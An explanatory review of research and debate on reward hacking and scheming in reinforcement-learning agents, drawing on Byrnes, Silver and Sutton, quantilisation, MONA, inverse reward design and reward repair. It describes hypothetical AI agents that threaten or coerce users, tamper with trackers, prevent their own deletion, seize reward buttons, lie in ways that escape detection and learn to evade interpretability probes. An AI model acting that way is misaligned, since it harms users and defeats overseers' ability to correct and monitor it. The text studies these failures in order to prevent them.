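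| Send messages all day | Pressure her to walk instead of seeing friends | 20,000 | 8 h | 60 | 4.0 |
| Get hold of the tracker by day | Attach it to a paint shaker for 16 hours | 115,200 | 8 h | 76 | 12.7 |
| Threaten her | Make her walk for 16 hours | 96,000 | 8 h | 60 | 11.6 |
| Edit the tracker's records | Enter a billion steps | 1,000,000,000 | 8 h | 76 | Over 100,000 |

The paint shaker and the forced exercise are Byrnes's examples. With these numbers, an assistant that can do both chooses the paint shaker, which is much better for the user. Closing off a harmless exploit can push an agent towards a harmful one. If the designers made a tracker that could not leave the user's wrist and secured its records, threatening her would become the assistant's best remaining policy.

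Even 16 hours of walking would not earn the maximum reward. An hour of walking earns 0.6 and an hour of sleep earns 0.125, so the assistant would gain by waking her earlier to walk more, until she could no longer keep going.

A designer might cap each of the three terms at 1. This helps a good deal, because the paint shaker now earns 2.2 a day, slightly less than good advice. However, editing the records and threatening the user both still earn 3, the maximum. The cap also doesn't limit what the assistant can gain by staying switched on. If the user deletes it after a year of good advice, it collects about 840. If it can stop her from deleting it and earn 3 a day for ten years, it collects 10,950.

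Silver and Sutton's Spanish tutor has a similar problem when it optimises over five years. Byrnes suggests that it could make copies of itself and earn or steal money to pay for better tutors, research into teaching Spanish, or a bribe for the examiner. A tutor that optimised only for the next hour would have little use for any of this, but it also could not make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want.

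Today's fitness apps cannot do most of what the table lists. The argument is about agents that could find and carry out such plans, and nobody has built one that learns from experience the way Silver and Sutton describe.

### Choosing among rewards

Silver and Sutton could answer that their scheme does not fix the formula. If the user is unhappy, her feedback changes it. Write w for the settings of the reward network and π(w) for the policy the agent learns under them. The top level then looks for

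the w that gives the highest user feedback on π(w)

Byrnes objects that this cannot help if every available w leads to bad behaviour. He imagines a network that sets the weights on 100 measurements, and calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". (He is careful to say that this is his reading of a vague description.) Suppose there are three candidates, and the numbers show how good the resulting behaviour is for the user:

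| Reward | Agent that can only advise | Agent that can do anything in the fitness table |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 | −100 |
| Sleep | 4 | −80 |
| Steps, sleep and heart rate | 8 | −50 |

The top level picks the third reward both times. This is the best choice in both cases, but it still leads to disaster with the strong agent.

This is a good objection to a weighted sum of measurements. It is less conclusive against Silver and Sutton's network, which could in principle represent a far wider range of rewards. Some of these might be acceptable when maximised, but the top level would have to find one and distinguish it from the many that only look good while the agent is weak. *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that the proposal does not explain which observations should become rewards, which should win when two conflict, or how the agent would adapt without exploiting the reward.

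### Whether distress would correct the agent

Silver gave a fuller defence on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes. He discussed the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He argued that if the system's overall goal were human well-being and it understood people's signs of distress, it would change its lower-level reward as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He said that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

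His reply is stronger than the snake pit example suggests, because the agent never has to reach the maximum of any one reward. The top level can keep changing the reward while pursuing the current one still does some good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a similar approach works if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts.

So the outcome depends on how fast the harm grows compared with how fast the reward is changed. Suppose a paperclip factory uses 10% of the available metal when people first become upset, and the top level takes a week to change the reward. If the factory doubles its use every week, it reaches 20% before the correction. If it doubles its use every day, it takes all the metal in less than four days.

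The agent must also not manipulate the signals used in its reward. Byrnes replies that an agent with human feedback in its reward can force people to give good feedback, and one rewarded for fewer signs of distress can suppress those signs. Silver and Sutton note that one can treat human feedback as the single overall reward and everything else as a means of maximising it. On that reading, the whole system has a reason to influence its users. Even if only the top level maximises feedback, the lower-level agent may learn that complaints lead to a new reward that is harder to earn, which would give it a reason to prevent them.

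Whether an agent would do this depends on how the two levels learn and what each can predict, and a sketch isn't detailed enough to show that. A detailed design might separate the two levels well enough. Byrnes asks Silver to publish one, with pseudocode for the reward function, so others can look for exploits in it.

### Sutton's public answer

Sutton has questioned the worry. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked, "are these AIs threatening us? They don't even exist yet." He suggested that people may be projecting hostility onto AIs they have not yet met. He had argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*

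Sutton's caution about unbuilt systems is reasonable, but it applies to his own proposal as much as to confident predictions of disaster. Byrnes points out that Sutton readily predicts the abilities of future agents by reasoning about their algorithms, and that one can reason about their motives in the same way.

Byrnes compares the situation to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. The Europeans would have benefited from peaceful trade, but many gained more by killing or enslaving people and taking their land. The comparison shows that cooperation can be profitable and still not happen. It doesn't show how likely that is with AI, which depends on what the agents want and how much stronger they are than people.

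If Sutton is right that some agents should eventually be autonomous, their reward matters even more, because people could no longer overrule it.

### Whether developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway

A reader of Byrnes's essay is more optimistic, arguing that reward hacking damages abilities as well as safety, so developers will have to solve it to make progress. An AI that does research is no use to its developer if it writes convincing papers with false results. If every patch only produces a subtler version of the same failure, progress will stop until somebody finds a real solution, which might also help with safety.

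Byrnes thinks a simple method could get round this for a while. The developer gives the agent a goal, such as earning a billion dollars, and presses a reward button only after the money has arrived and she has checked how the agent made it. People can judge many results without understanding how to produce them. For example, anybody can tell whether an umbrella keeps the rain off. The agent would have to learn from very few rewards, but Byrnes expects researchers to solve that problem on the way to human-level AI. The method would then work until the agent could seize the button.

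The reader replies that waiting for people to check results is slow and expensive, and that an agent capable of earning a billion dollars could probably seize the button already. If it chose not to, the reader adds, that would be a good sign about its motives. Byrnes agrees, but he is considering an agent that would seize the button but can't yet reach it. The designers could keep the button in a guarded bunker, which would delay the problem and let them earn more in the meantime.

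Byrnes and the reader disagree most about whether such agents could do the safety research themselves. Byrnes thinks an agent rewarded by a button press would produce arguments that convince people, and that people are bad at judging arguments about alignment, as the field's long disputes show. The reader thinks checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. Both can be right about different questions, since it is easy to check a bank balance but hard to check whether a new agent will remain safe once it is stronger than its designers.

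Later events have fit neither view well. In the same exchange in 2025, Byrnes expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without new ideas. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol was still cheating in METR's tests. But models became much more capable over that period, so unsolved reward hacking had not stopped progress. This evidence comes from language models and may have little bearing on agents that learn almost everything from reward.

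### Agents that do not pursue reward

The fitness table assumes that the assistant will look for whatever earns the most. Alex Turner's objection is that training may never give an agent that aim. In a simple learning method, each reward changes the network's weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a|s)

Here a is the action that the agent took in state s, G is the return that followed, α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward strengthens whatever led to the action. An assistant that has spent 1,000 days giving advice without touching a tracker has never been rewarded for tampering, and it may not care about the number at all.

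It might even refuse to tamper, as a person may refuse an addictive drug. Another reader of Byrnes's essay gives the example of a mathematician offered a pill that would make her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis. She would probably turn it down, because she wants the proof.

Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that every trained agent pursues reward, but it is less clear how far it applies to Silver and Sutton's agents. Silver and Sutton suggest a world model that predicts reward and a planner that uses those predictions. Such an agent would not have to find the paint shaker by accident, because its model could predict a reward of 12.7 before the agent had tried it. Their agents would also never stop learning, so one that tampered once, for any reason, would receive the reward and become more likely to tamper again.

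Byrnes mainly answers that the dispute makes little difference to people's safety. An agent that doesn't want reward can still be dangerous if it wants something else and does not care whether people live or die. An agent with many goals would be no safer than an agent with one if none of them included concern for people. An agent with no goals might be harmless, but he expects researchers to treat that as a defect and keep working until their agents can carry out long projects.

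He thinks everyday experience misleads us about how easily concern arises. In his essay, he imagines watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. Most people feel a slight pull to do as others do, particularly if they like Ahmed. Someone without social drives learns only that queueing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue if she wants some. Language models get their considerate habits from pretraining, which turns what people wrote directly into what the model writes. An agent that learns from reward alone would have neither social drives nor this pretraining.

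Training might still produce concern by accident. An assistant that happens to be kind will often please its users, and the reward will strengthen whatever made it kind. Byrnes doubts this, because a simpler aim usually fits the reward better. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever its supervisor smiles, and over 1,000 episodes she smiles after 950 kind acts and 50 pieces of flattery. The aim of making her smile fits all 1,000 rewards, while kindness fits only 950. A smile is also easier to recognise than kindness and comes closer in time to the reward.

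These are reasons to expect indifference, but they don't prove it. A network does not always learn the aim that best fits its rewards, and goal misgeneralisation could occasionally benefit people. Byrnes himself believes that the human brain learns by reinforcement and that most people still come to care about others. He attributes this to something unusual in the brain's innate reward, which no one can yet write as code.

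## Designs meant to withstand more pressure

Since nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes an agent care about people, researchers have looked for designs that would do less damage when the reward is flawed. Some limit how hard the agent searches. Some have the agent treat the reward function as evidence of what its designers want, and others let the reward depend on the agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour.

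### Choosing at random among good plans

An agent that maximises a proxy reward picks the plan with the highest score, which may be the plan whose score is most mistaken. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* as a milder alternative. The designer supplies a *base policy* that produces familiar and mostly safe plans, such as those a human worker would make. The agent ranks these plans by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

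If the base policy produces plan a with probability p(a), the agent picks it with probability p(a)/q when it belongs to the top fraction, and never picks it otherwise. Let c(a) be the harm the plan does, which is never below 0. Then

expected harm ≤ sum over plans of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm under the base policy)

With q = 1%, the agent does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base policy. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful or how the proxy goes wrong.

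Suppose one in 100,000 of the base policy's plans is disastrous, and the proxy gives it the highest score of all. A maximiser would choose it every time. If the scores follow a normal distribution, quantilisation gives:

| Top fraction, q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base policy | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1% |
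| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10% |

From the top row to the bottom, the average score slightly more than doubles while the possible risk grows a thousandfold. Best-of-n, which Gao and colleagues used on language models, has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If one in 50 of its plans were disastrous, a limit of 100 times that rate would be above 100% and so rule nothing out. The limit also weakens when the agent quantilises many decisions separately. With q = 10%, quantilising ten decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but then the base policy has to produce good long plans by itself.

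Quantilisation also removes most of what makes a strong agent impressive. AlphaGo estimated that a human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing its famous move on the fifth line. A quantiliser with human play as its base policy and q = 1% would have made that move at most 1% of the time.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The KL penalty used on language models also keeps an agent near a base policy, by comparing how likely the two are to take each action. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend comparing occupancy measures instead, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state.

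They start from how designers come to trust a proxy such as average speed, which is associated with shorter commutes when people drive as usual. They call a proxy *correlated* if it rises and falls with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as training an agent on such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy does. The automated cars that stopped on the ramp meet this definition because typical human drivers get a higher true return.

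How far the agent can safely move depends on the correlation, r. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The agent can raise the average error only by changing how often it visits each state. The *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* limits how much it can gain this way:

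χ² = sum over states and actions of (new frequency − base frequency)²/(base frequency)

The average error can rise by at most √χ², which gives

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

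Occupancy can change a great deal even when actions hardly change. For example, a robot might run for 1,000 steps, starting in a corridor with a side room that it never leaves once inside. At each step in the corridor, the base policy enters the room with a probability of 0.01% and the trained policy with a probability of 1%. Their action probabilities differ by about one percentage point in the corridor and not at all in the room. But the trained policy spends about 90% of its time in the room, compared with 5% for the base policy, and the χ² divergence between their occupancies is about 16.

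The χ² divergence also works better when errors are rare but enormous. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence fell towards 0 as the policy exploited ever larger errors, whereas χ² would rise from about 10,000 to about 100 million. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that penalising χ² between occupancy measures prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four settings, including training from human feedback.

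*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that their method needs a base policy that already does reasonably well. A hospital or a traffic authority may have one, but someone who wants an AI to do what nobody has done before does not. Byrnes makes this objection in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He expects advanced agents to be useful because they invent and carry out new strategies, and a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would prevent those strategies as well as the exploits.

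### Approving one step at a time

Another way to limit an agent is to shorten its horizon, as in the design for an agent in a sealed room. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a version called *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA. An overseer rates each step by how useful she expects it to be in the long run. Training then strengthens or weakens that step based only on this rating and the step's immediate reward, not on what happens later.

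Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates the tests, and the program earns a reward for the share of them that it passes:

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's rating | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Ones that any program passes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, which favours the worthless tests. Under MONA, the later reward does not affect how the agent writes tests, so the agent learns to write thorough ones.

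Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a coding task of this kind, loan decisions and a gridworld. In the gridworld, the designers wanted the agent to push only one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and push in others. With MONA, it pushed in only one box, although nobody had told the overseer about the camera trick.

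MONA protects against reward hacking that takes several steps, but it still rewards a single step that fools the overseer, as any other method would.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes accepts that MONA discourages long-term schemes but rejects it mainly because the agent would be too weak. An overseer can approve only steps whose value she recognises in advance. Silver and Sutton made the same complaint about human ratings, and an overseer might well have rejected AlphaGo's famous move. Byrnes thinks today's methods for training language models are partly short-sighted in the same way, and that this has limited the damage from their rewards. He expects developers to give up some of that protection as they pursue more capable models.

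### Making a gamble unattractive

A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) suggests changing how much the agent values large rewards. Drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, the reader would give it a strong aversion to risk. If w is the agent's wealth, its utility is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how cautious it is. Utility can never exceed 1, so even control of the whole world is worth at most 1. If seizing power works with probability p and failure leaves the agent with nothing, the attempt is worth at most p. With α = 1, a certain payment of 5 is worth 0.993, which beats a 99% chance of taking over. A payment of 10 beats a 99.99% chance.

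But the agent has to be almost certain that people will pay. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that they won't, the offer of 5 has an expected utility of only 0.973, and the agent prefers the 99% gamble. Training also has to produce an agent that has this utility function.

Byrnes raised a practical difficulty in an exchange below *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If a company pays for a safety plan as soon as it sounds convincing, it may get one that sounds convincing but doesn't work. If it waits to see whether the plan prevents a catastrophe, a bad plan may lead to everyone's death before the company can withhold payment. The reader replied that an agent this cautious would prefer a nearly certain reduction in risk to a gamble on removing all of it, and so would have little reason to act on its own.

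### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another reader of *Reward Function Design* distinguishes agents that pursue the reward itself from agents that treat it as evidence about something else they pursue. An agent of the second kind would hesitate before doing anything irreversible, because later evidence might show that it had misunderstood. Byrnes replies that a reward function is whatever code sits in a certain place in the algorithm, and that the rest of the algorithm determines what the agent comes to care about. Designers who want an agent to have this kind of doubt therefore have to build it into the algorithm.

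Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2017 with *inverse reward design*. Their agent assumes that its designers chose the reward function because it led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. It considers many possible true rewards and gives each one a probability:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The middle term is high if an agent that optimises the written reward in the designers' environments also scores well under the true reward.

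"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to cross a landscape to reach a target. The designers gave sensible reward values to grass and dirt paths, but they never thought about lava and left its value at 0. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight across the lava to save time. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that the environments the designers had in mind contained no lava. The reward function would have worked equally well there whatever value it gave lava, so the 0 is not evidence of lava's true value.

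Suppose each step costs 1, the short route takes 6 steps with two of them on lava, and the safe route takes 10. The robot considers three equally likely values for a lava cell:

| True value of a lava cell | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |

The short route is better on average, at −6, so uncertainty alone would not keep the robot off the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also made the robot cautious, so it compares the routes' worst cases and takes the safe route.

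A robot this cautious would also avoid a harmless new carpet, and in an open environment nearly everything is new in some respect. The robot could ask its designers whether carpets are fine, but they would then have to answer a great many such questions.

A more basic limit is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward works well in the environments the designers had in mind. That assumption fails in CoastRunners, where OpenAI chose the score as the reward for that specific game and it was still the wrong reward. An agent that assumed the score was a good reward there would have inferred that circling in the lagoon was roughly what OpenAI wanted.

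### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Designers can correct the reward exactly when they have a complete list of exploits, as they do for the cleaning gridworld but not for a city. Osei shows that each piece of dirt the gridworld's sensor no longer detects must be in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. The rise in the sensor's reading therefore equals the number of pieces in the bin plus the number hidden or held. If the designer stops the robot once K pieces are hidden or held, the number in the bin must be at least the rise minus K.

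*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, looks for the exploits by watching the agent. The true reward always equals the written one plus some correction:

r = r(written) + g

A neural network learns g in rounds. The researchers train an agent on the current reward, then show a person pairs of runs. One run in each pair comes from this agent and the other from a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system. The person says which run is better, the network updates g, and training starts again. Unlike the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, the reference may be fairly poor, as long as it provides a useful contrast.

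Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 in a run of lifting and dropping the same parcel, and a reference policy earns 2 by delivering two different ones. The person prefers the honest run. The method assumes that people prefer run A to run B with probability

1/(1 + e^(return of B − return of A))

Under the written reward, this would give her choice a probability of only 0.03%. If g subtracts 10 from the lift-and-drop run, the probability rises to 88%.

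Adding 10 to the honest run would explain her choice equally well. To settle the matter, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues minimise

(disagreement with people's choices) + λ₁ × (squared corrections to pairs that the written reward ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (squared corrections to the better run in other pairs)

The last two terms leave the reward unchanged where it already works, and otherwise favour lowering the reward for the bad run. This suits most known cases of reward hacking, in which the written reward is too high for some behaviour. Since the written reward is sometimes too low instead, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink from round to round.

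On the simulators from Pan and colleagues and the tomato gridworld, the method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. They also proved that, in small environments, a variant of the method has total losses during learning that grow no faster than an earlier method's, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a run. In the experiments, a formula replaced the person making the comparisons.

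The method can repair an exploit only after an agent has used it and someone has recognised that it is bad. In a simulator, waiting for this to happen does little harm. But if the exploit is to disable the people giving feedback, they cannot provide the feedback needed to correct it.

### Why punishing lies rewards careful lies

In all these designs, the reward comes from what the agent does or from the state of the world. Byrnes calls such rewards *behaviourist*, after the psychologists who studied behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. The term covers game scores, test results and reward models. He argues that strong reinforcement learning on these rewards leads to *scheming*, in which an agent cooperates while it looks for a chance to escape control.

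Suppose a lie earns an agent a reward of 1, and its developers subtract 20 whenever they detect one. If they detect half of the agent's lies, each lie earns −9 on average, less than the 0 it gets for honesty. If the agent lies so carefully that they detect only 1%, each lie earns 0.8 on average. Raising the penalty to 200 makes those lies worse than honesty, but if they detect only 0.1% of the agent's lies, each lie again earns 0.8. Lying earns more than honesty whenever the chance of detection is below the gain divided by the penalty, so unless detection is perfect, a larger penalty trains the agent to lie in ways that are harder to detect.

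Byrnes argues that the agent won't necessarily learn the simpler rule of never lying, because agents learn rules with exceptions all the time. A program that plays Pac-Man learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue, and "don't lie unless nobody can find out" is hardly more complicated.

Developers could set traps, called honeypots, that offer the agent a fake chance to misbehave and punish it for trying. Byrnes recommends them as a check on an agent but doubts that they would change what it wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards dead, the prisoner will leave, because he has learned which attempts fail but still wants to escape.

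The comparison with a prisoner is partly circular. A prisoner wants freedom for reasons that the guards did not create and cannot change, whereas training shapes an agent's wants from the start. Punishment in training could therefore weaken the wish that leads the agent to lie. But if some undetected lies keep earning rewards, training also strengthens that wish, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

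Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is most hopeful about reward functions that become more intelligent along with the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might detect enough bad behaviour to keep an agent from getting much worse, though he expects them to miss some. He also admits that his main argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning does not always find the policy with the highest return.

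A reward that depends on the agent's thoughts is not necessarily safe either. To be safer, it would have to respond to thoughts about the right things. Byrnes classes curiosity as a non-behaviourist reward because it depends on the agent's own predictions. But the agent's prediction errors have nothing to do with whether people are well, and he believes that curiosity makes an agent harder to align.

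### Evidence from people

Byrnes thinks such rewards exist because people seem to have them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a being that offers someone a small cup of bubble tea for her spouse. If she accepts, it will destroy a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody on Earth will ever find out. Most people would still refuse. An agent with a behaviourist reward would lose nothing by accepting.

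His explanation is that the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. A person who believes that someone is in pain feels bad at once, even if she sees and hears nothing.

This requires an unusual kind of learning, which Byrnes illustrates with a spider. Genes can build a detector that produces fear at the sight of a big spider, but not one that responds to knowing a spider is near. If only the sight produced a negative reward, a person would feel better as soon as she closed her eyes, and would learn to respond to spiders that way. Byrnes therefore proposes a learned predictor that sits between her thoughts and the reward. While she can see the spider, the predictor learns which thoughts go with it. Afterwards those thoughts alone make it produce a real negative reward, even when her eyes are closed.

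He thinks compassion works in a similar way. When inborn detectors respond to faces, voices or touch, a predictor learns what thinking about a person is like. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but keeps responding, so people do not gradually learn that it is fine to harm friends who are out of sight.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two such drives that might be useful in an AI. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that people we admire think well of us, and Byrnes believes that it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. He would not rely on sympathy alone, because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might put everyone on heroin. Pride in respecting people's wishes could restrain it if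 neither drive overwhelms the other, but he does not know what balance would achieve this.

These drives could also attach to the wrong things. An AI might feel nothing for people, as most people feel nothing for bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might prefer seeming honest to being honest, because it learns more from people's reactions about how it comes across than about whether it is telling the truth. To encourage real honesty, Byrnes would give the AI a strong dislike of being confused, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls the plan convoluted and is not sure why this dislike seems to grow into such pride in people like himself.

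One objection is that nobody knows how the brain does this. Byrnes's account of the predictor is a hypothesis. He says a full model of human emotions would help with any way of building a predictor, but that none exists.

People are also weaker evidence than the story about the aliens suggests. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that for most of history, people lived beside slaves, saw them suffer every day and did not object. The reader thinks much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which an AI could learn from text without human drives. This fits the better behaviour of language models, but it doesn't explain why an agent that understands a moral argument would act on it. Decent behaviour among people of roughly equal power also doesn't show how they would behave if they had far more power than others. Byrnes has wavered on this, and now thinks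 some kinds of pride would survive an extreme imbalance of power, though not automatically.

### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes considers agents in which one process learns what the world is like and another learns what to want. The second process adjusts the agent's desires, held in its value function, by comparing them with the rewards the agent receives. Byrnes calls this adjustment *sculpting* and sees danger both in continuing it and in stopping it.

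If training continues, the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. For example, a fitness assistant that at first wants its user to be healthy ends up wanting her tracker to show a high number.

Suppose the assistant's developers stop adjusting it on day 100, while it still wants her to be healthy. Its idea of health combines things that occurred together during those 100 days, such as walking, sleeping well and having a slow heartbeat. Then a new drug gives people a slow heartbeat and removes their need for sleep, but dulls their emotions. The assistant has to decide whether people who take the drug are healthy, and no further reward will correct it if it is wrong. Byrnes calls this problem *concept extrapolation*. People can ask themselves how they feel about a new case, so their concepts seem to extend naturally, but an AI without human feelings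 has nothing similar to consult.

Choosing when to stop training is also hard. Early stopping works when an agent learns what its designers want before it learns the flaws in the reward. Byrnes thinks the order is often reversed, with an agent learning to avoid annoying people before it has any idea of honesty.

An agent may also stop the process itself, like a person who refuses an addictive drug. This is good if its present desires are good, but it would also preserve bad ones. Which desires survive could depend on the order in which the agent happened to acquire them.

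There may be no perfect stopping point in the middle, because an agent can have learned to exploit one flaw in its reward and still misunderstand a situation it has never met. Byrnes had hoped that selective pauses, like those in his account of compassion, explained part of why people are kind, but he withdrew the connection in 2026. He now thinks that pausing by itself produces phobias and excessive caution, and that people refuse the bubble tea because their reward responds to the right belief. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the adjustment continue, as it does in people, and rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it considers important.

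### Learning to get past the thought-reader

A reward that responds to thoughts needs some way of reading them. In an artificial network, this could be a *probe*, a small program that estimates from the network's internal activity whether, for example, it is planning to deceive someone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, warned in 2022 that training against such a detector partly produces better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against a detector the "Most Forbidden Technique", because it makes the detector unreliable when people need it to find out what a model is doing.

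Suppose a probe for deception in an ordinary language model adds up the activity of certain units, and training penalises a high total. Training can reduce the total by making the model less deceptive or by moving the same deceptive plan to other units, and both changes earn the same reward.

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes agrees about language models but argues that a brain-like agent could avoid the most direct form of the problem. Its beliefs would change only to improve its predictions, and rewards would change only its desires. If the probe reads the beliefs, a penalty would not directly change what the probe reads.

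A week later, he added a correction. Suppose the agent can already think of three plans:

| Plan | Reward for the task | Penalty from the probe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deceive in a way the probe detects | 8 | −10 | −2 |
| Deceive in a way it misses | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Training would not rewrite the agent's beliefs to create the last plan, but if the agent ever tries that plan by chance, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. This is the argument about careful lies, applied to the agent's thoughts. A reader of Byrnes's essay on scheming asked whether that argument applies to any imperfect reward, including those based on the agent's thoughts, and Byrnes accepted that it applies to at least some of them.

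People also find ways to avoid acting on their own social drives. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can help, but can also look away or decide that the sufferer does not matter. Byrnes treats this as evidence that separating beliefs from desires helps but does not solve the problem.

It is also unclear how to build the separation into today's models, which store what they know and what they tend to do in the same weights. One suggestion in the discussion of Byrnes's essay is to let the probe's penalty change only the weights that hold desires. Nobody has shown that a language model has such weights, or that training could create them without making it less capable.

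*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) distinguishes researching these methods from using them in the most advanced models. Critics fear that if the research succeeds, companies will adopt the methods and lose the ability to audit their models. The essay argues that adoption is less likely in the near future, because companies would have to change training systems they have carefully optimised. Small experiments could measure how quickly a model learns to evade a probe, as long as researchers keep a second way of reading the model's internals that they never use in training.
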